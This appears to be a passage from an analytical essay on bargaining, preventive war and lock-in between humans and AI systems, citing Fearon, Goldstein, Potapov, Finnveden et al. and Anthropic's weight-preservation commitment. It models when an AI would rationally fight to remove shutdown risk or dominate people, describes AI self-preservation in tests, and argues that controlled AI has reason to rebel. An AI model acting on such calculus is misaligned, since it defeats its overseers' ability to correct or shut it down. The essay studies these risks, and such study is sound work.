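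Whether people have reason to attack depends on the size of the shift in power. If their chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, the AI would have to leave them 32 in the second round. A bargain could then give them as much as 132, and they would have no reason to attack. Fearon therefore attributes preventive war to the inability to make binding promises, not simply to one side's growth. If the AI could bind itself, even very fast growth need not lead to war.

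Goldstein expects AI to grow quickly because developers can predictably improve models with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help build better ones. He cites research suggesting that sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, because gradual ones leave time to bargain.

A compromise can also change the balance of power. If an AI agrees to an off-switch, it becomes weaker and has less to bargain with next time. If people agree to let it improve itself a little, it becomes slightly stronger. Goldstein thinks this makes such bargains unusually difficult.

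Preventive war can break out even when neither side undervalues the other. People might believe that free AI systems would be worth a great deal in the long run, and still attack because they expected those systems to dominate them later. The AI might expect the attack and strike first. The risk of a takeover was a fixed number in the invented partnership, but in a real conflict it would depend partly on what each side expected the other to do.

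The danger also exists between groups of people. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to claim that the risk of war is significant shortly before one state develops superintelligence. That state could promise to leave its rivals independent, but they would have little reason to rely on the promise once it could defeat them easily.

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. A border would give both sides an obvious line to respect, as rivers and coastlines have done in human wars. He also proposes including AI systems in democratic institutions. Without this, he thinks people will quite likely keep AI systems in something like slavery, which would give them a strong reason to rebel.

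His analysis does not extend to systems much stronger than people. People don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, and a superintelligence that could win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to bargain with us. People and AI systems would therefore need to reach a settlement while each can still hurt the other, which is also when each has most reason to fear what the other will become.

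### Leaving Earth

An AI that wanted to be safe from people could move away instead of ruling them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) proposes that an AI could cooperate with people while it built an industry in space that needed less and less from Earth. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and space has far more energy and raw material than Earth does. Potapov uses Mars as an example because it has water ice, carbon dioxide and most of the elements that industry needs. He thinks the project might take several decades to a century.

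The proposal builds on a model by Saklakov in which an AI chooses between accepting some risk of shutdown and fighting to remove it. In a simple version, the AI gets 1 unit of benefit for each year it runs and values each year 1 percent less than the one before. Its future is worth 100 units if nobody can shut it down, and about 50 if people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down each year. A war it was sure to win would then be worthwhile if fighting reduced its benefit by less than about 50 units.

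Suppose the AI's base in space reduced its yearly chance of shutdown to 0.1 percent. Its future would be worth about 91 without a war, so fighting would make sense only if the AI lost less than about 9 in the war. It would have less to fear from free people and so less reason to dominate them. It would also keep them as an independent source of ideas, and they would keep most of their own options.

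The weakness is that independence also reduces what an AI would lose by going to war. An AI that relied on Earth's factories might lose 60 by attacking, so it would keep the peace. Once it had its own factories, it might lose only 5, which is less than 9, so it would attack. Potapov doesn't calculate which of the two would fall faster. He argues that Earth would matter less to an AI with plenty of resources elsewhere. But Yudkowsky's point about sunlight applies here, because an AI could have nearly all of the Sun's energy and still want the rest.

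People would also have to let the project happen. A half-finished industrial base in space is the kind of growing power that can provoke a preventive attack, and an AI that had almost finished one would be hard to stop. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't attack later. Robots working far from Earth would also need looser supervision, which would make it harder to notice if their goals were changing.

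His proposal still weakens one argument for domination. An agent that wants security and resources has choices besides submission and conquest, at least while there is somewhere else to go. Leaving doesn't help an agent whose goals concern people themselves, such as one that wants to change how they live.

### What storage keeps

A dominant agent might think it can keep its options by saving copies of whatever it subdues. It could store people's books, scan their brains as Alexander imagined, or save a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system responds.

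The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds duplicate seeds from collections around the world. War in Syria cut researchers off from a major collection near Aleppo, and in 2015 they began withdrawing their duplicates from Svalbard to grow the plants again elsewhere. Storage made temporary a loss that could have been permanent. But frozen seeds don't adapt to new pests or a warmer climate the way crops in farmers' fields do, and some of those adaptations will never be in the vault unless someone collects the seeds later.

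A brain scan goes out of date in the same way. The agent also loses whatever would have come from the children the person would have taught, or from the person's arguments with people who never existed because the agent intervened. A restarted copy could develop in new directions, but its development would depend on the world the agent restarted it in and on what the agent let it do.

Good storage can make domination more attractive. In the invented example, suppose the agent keeps a record that gives it 10 in the cases where a partnership would have succeeded. Subordinating the other mind now is then worth 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9 instead of 6. Waiting is still better if there is no risk of takeover, but the agent will now wait only if that risk is below about 7 percent, compared with 12 percent before. A perfect record would remove the agent's reason to wait, however much its subordinate lost.

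AI developers have begun to treat deleting a model as a decision they might regret. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used extensively inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It reasoned that some users value particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and that a model might have morally relevant preferences about its retirement. It also cited tests with fictional scenarios in which some Claude models had taken harmful steps to avoid replacement. Anthropic said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

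Storage preserves more of an AI model than of a person, because a copy of the weights is exact, while a brain scan may leave something out. Most deployed models also don't keep learning by changing their weights, so a model in storage loses less development than a person would. But it does lose the chance to be used on new problems, and its successors take over the conversations in which it might have proved useful in some unexpected way.

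If a company discovered that its recent models shared a fault, a saved older model might help it find out when the fault appeared or catch errors that the newer ones missed, even if the older model was weaker overall. Deleting old models would save very little money and permanently remove that possibility.

However, the commitment doesn't reduce the company's power over its models. Anthropic decides whether to run a stored model again, and outsiders have no obvious way to make it keep its promise. A model with public weights is better protected against deletion, because thousands of people may have copies. But publishing weights is also irreversible, so the developer can't get those copies back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

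### How long a settlement could last

Domination by humans has never lasted indefinitely, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and officials reinterpret old orders. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these limits. They conclude that institutions run by AI could probably keep pursuing a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

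Their argument starts from the fact that digital information needn't decay. An institution could store several copies of its goals and regularly compare them. If each digit in a copy had a one in a million chance of being corrupted between comparisons, and the errors were independent, the majority of three copies would get a given digit wrong roughly three times in a trillion. More copies would make such errors rarer. The institution could also store the AI systems that first interpreted its goals, and restart them to check whether their successors had drifted.

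Such an institution would need enough power to defeat any rival, and copies in enough places to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues claim that building one would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it. The hardest part may be building an AI that faithfully pursues the intended goals. The institution could preserve a badly specified goal just as well as a good one.

Lock-in would make the world lose far more from a closed option. If free people would have produced one unit of value each year, a tyrant who suppressed them for 30 years would prevent 30 units, while an AI that did so for a million years would prevent a million. But the difference might hardly matter to the AI. If it valued each year 1 percent less than the one before, it would count the first 30 years as a loss of 26 units and all later years combined, even if they went on forever, as a loss of only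 74 more. If it didn't care about what people produced, it wouldn't count any of this as a loss.

An agent unsure of its own goals would have more reason to hesitate, because it might later want something its institutions would prevent. It could lock in only a few rules and leave room to change the rest. An agent certain of its goals would lock them all in, even if it was wrong to be certain.

The same technology could also help people and AI systems live as equals. Preventive war happens because a growing power can't credibly promise to respect a bargain after it becomes strong enough to break it. If both sides could build an institution to enforce the bargain, and check that it would, people would have less reason to attack early and the AI would have less reason to expect an attack. Neither side could inspect the other's AI well enough to do this today. They would also have to agree on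 which parts of the treaty later generations could change, since a mistake in the permanent parts could last as long as the peace.
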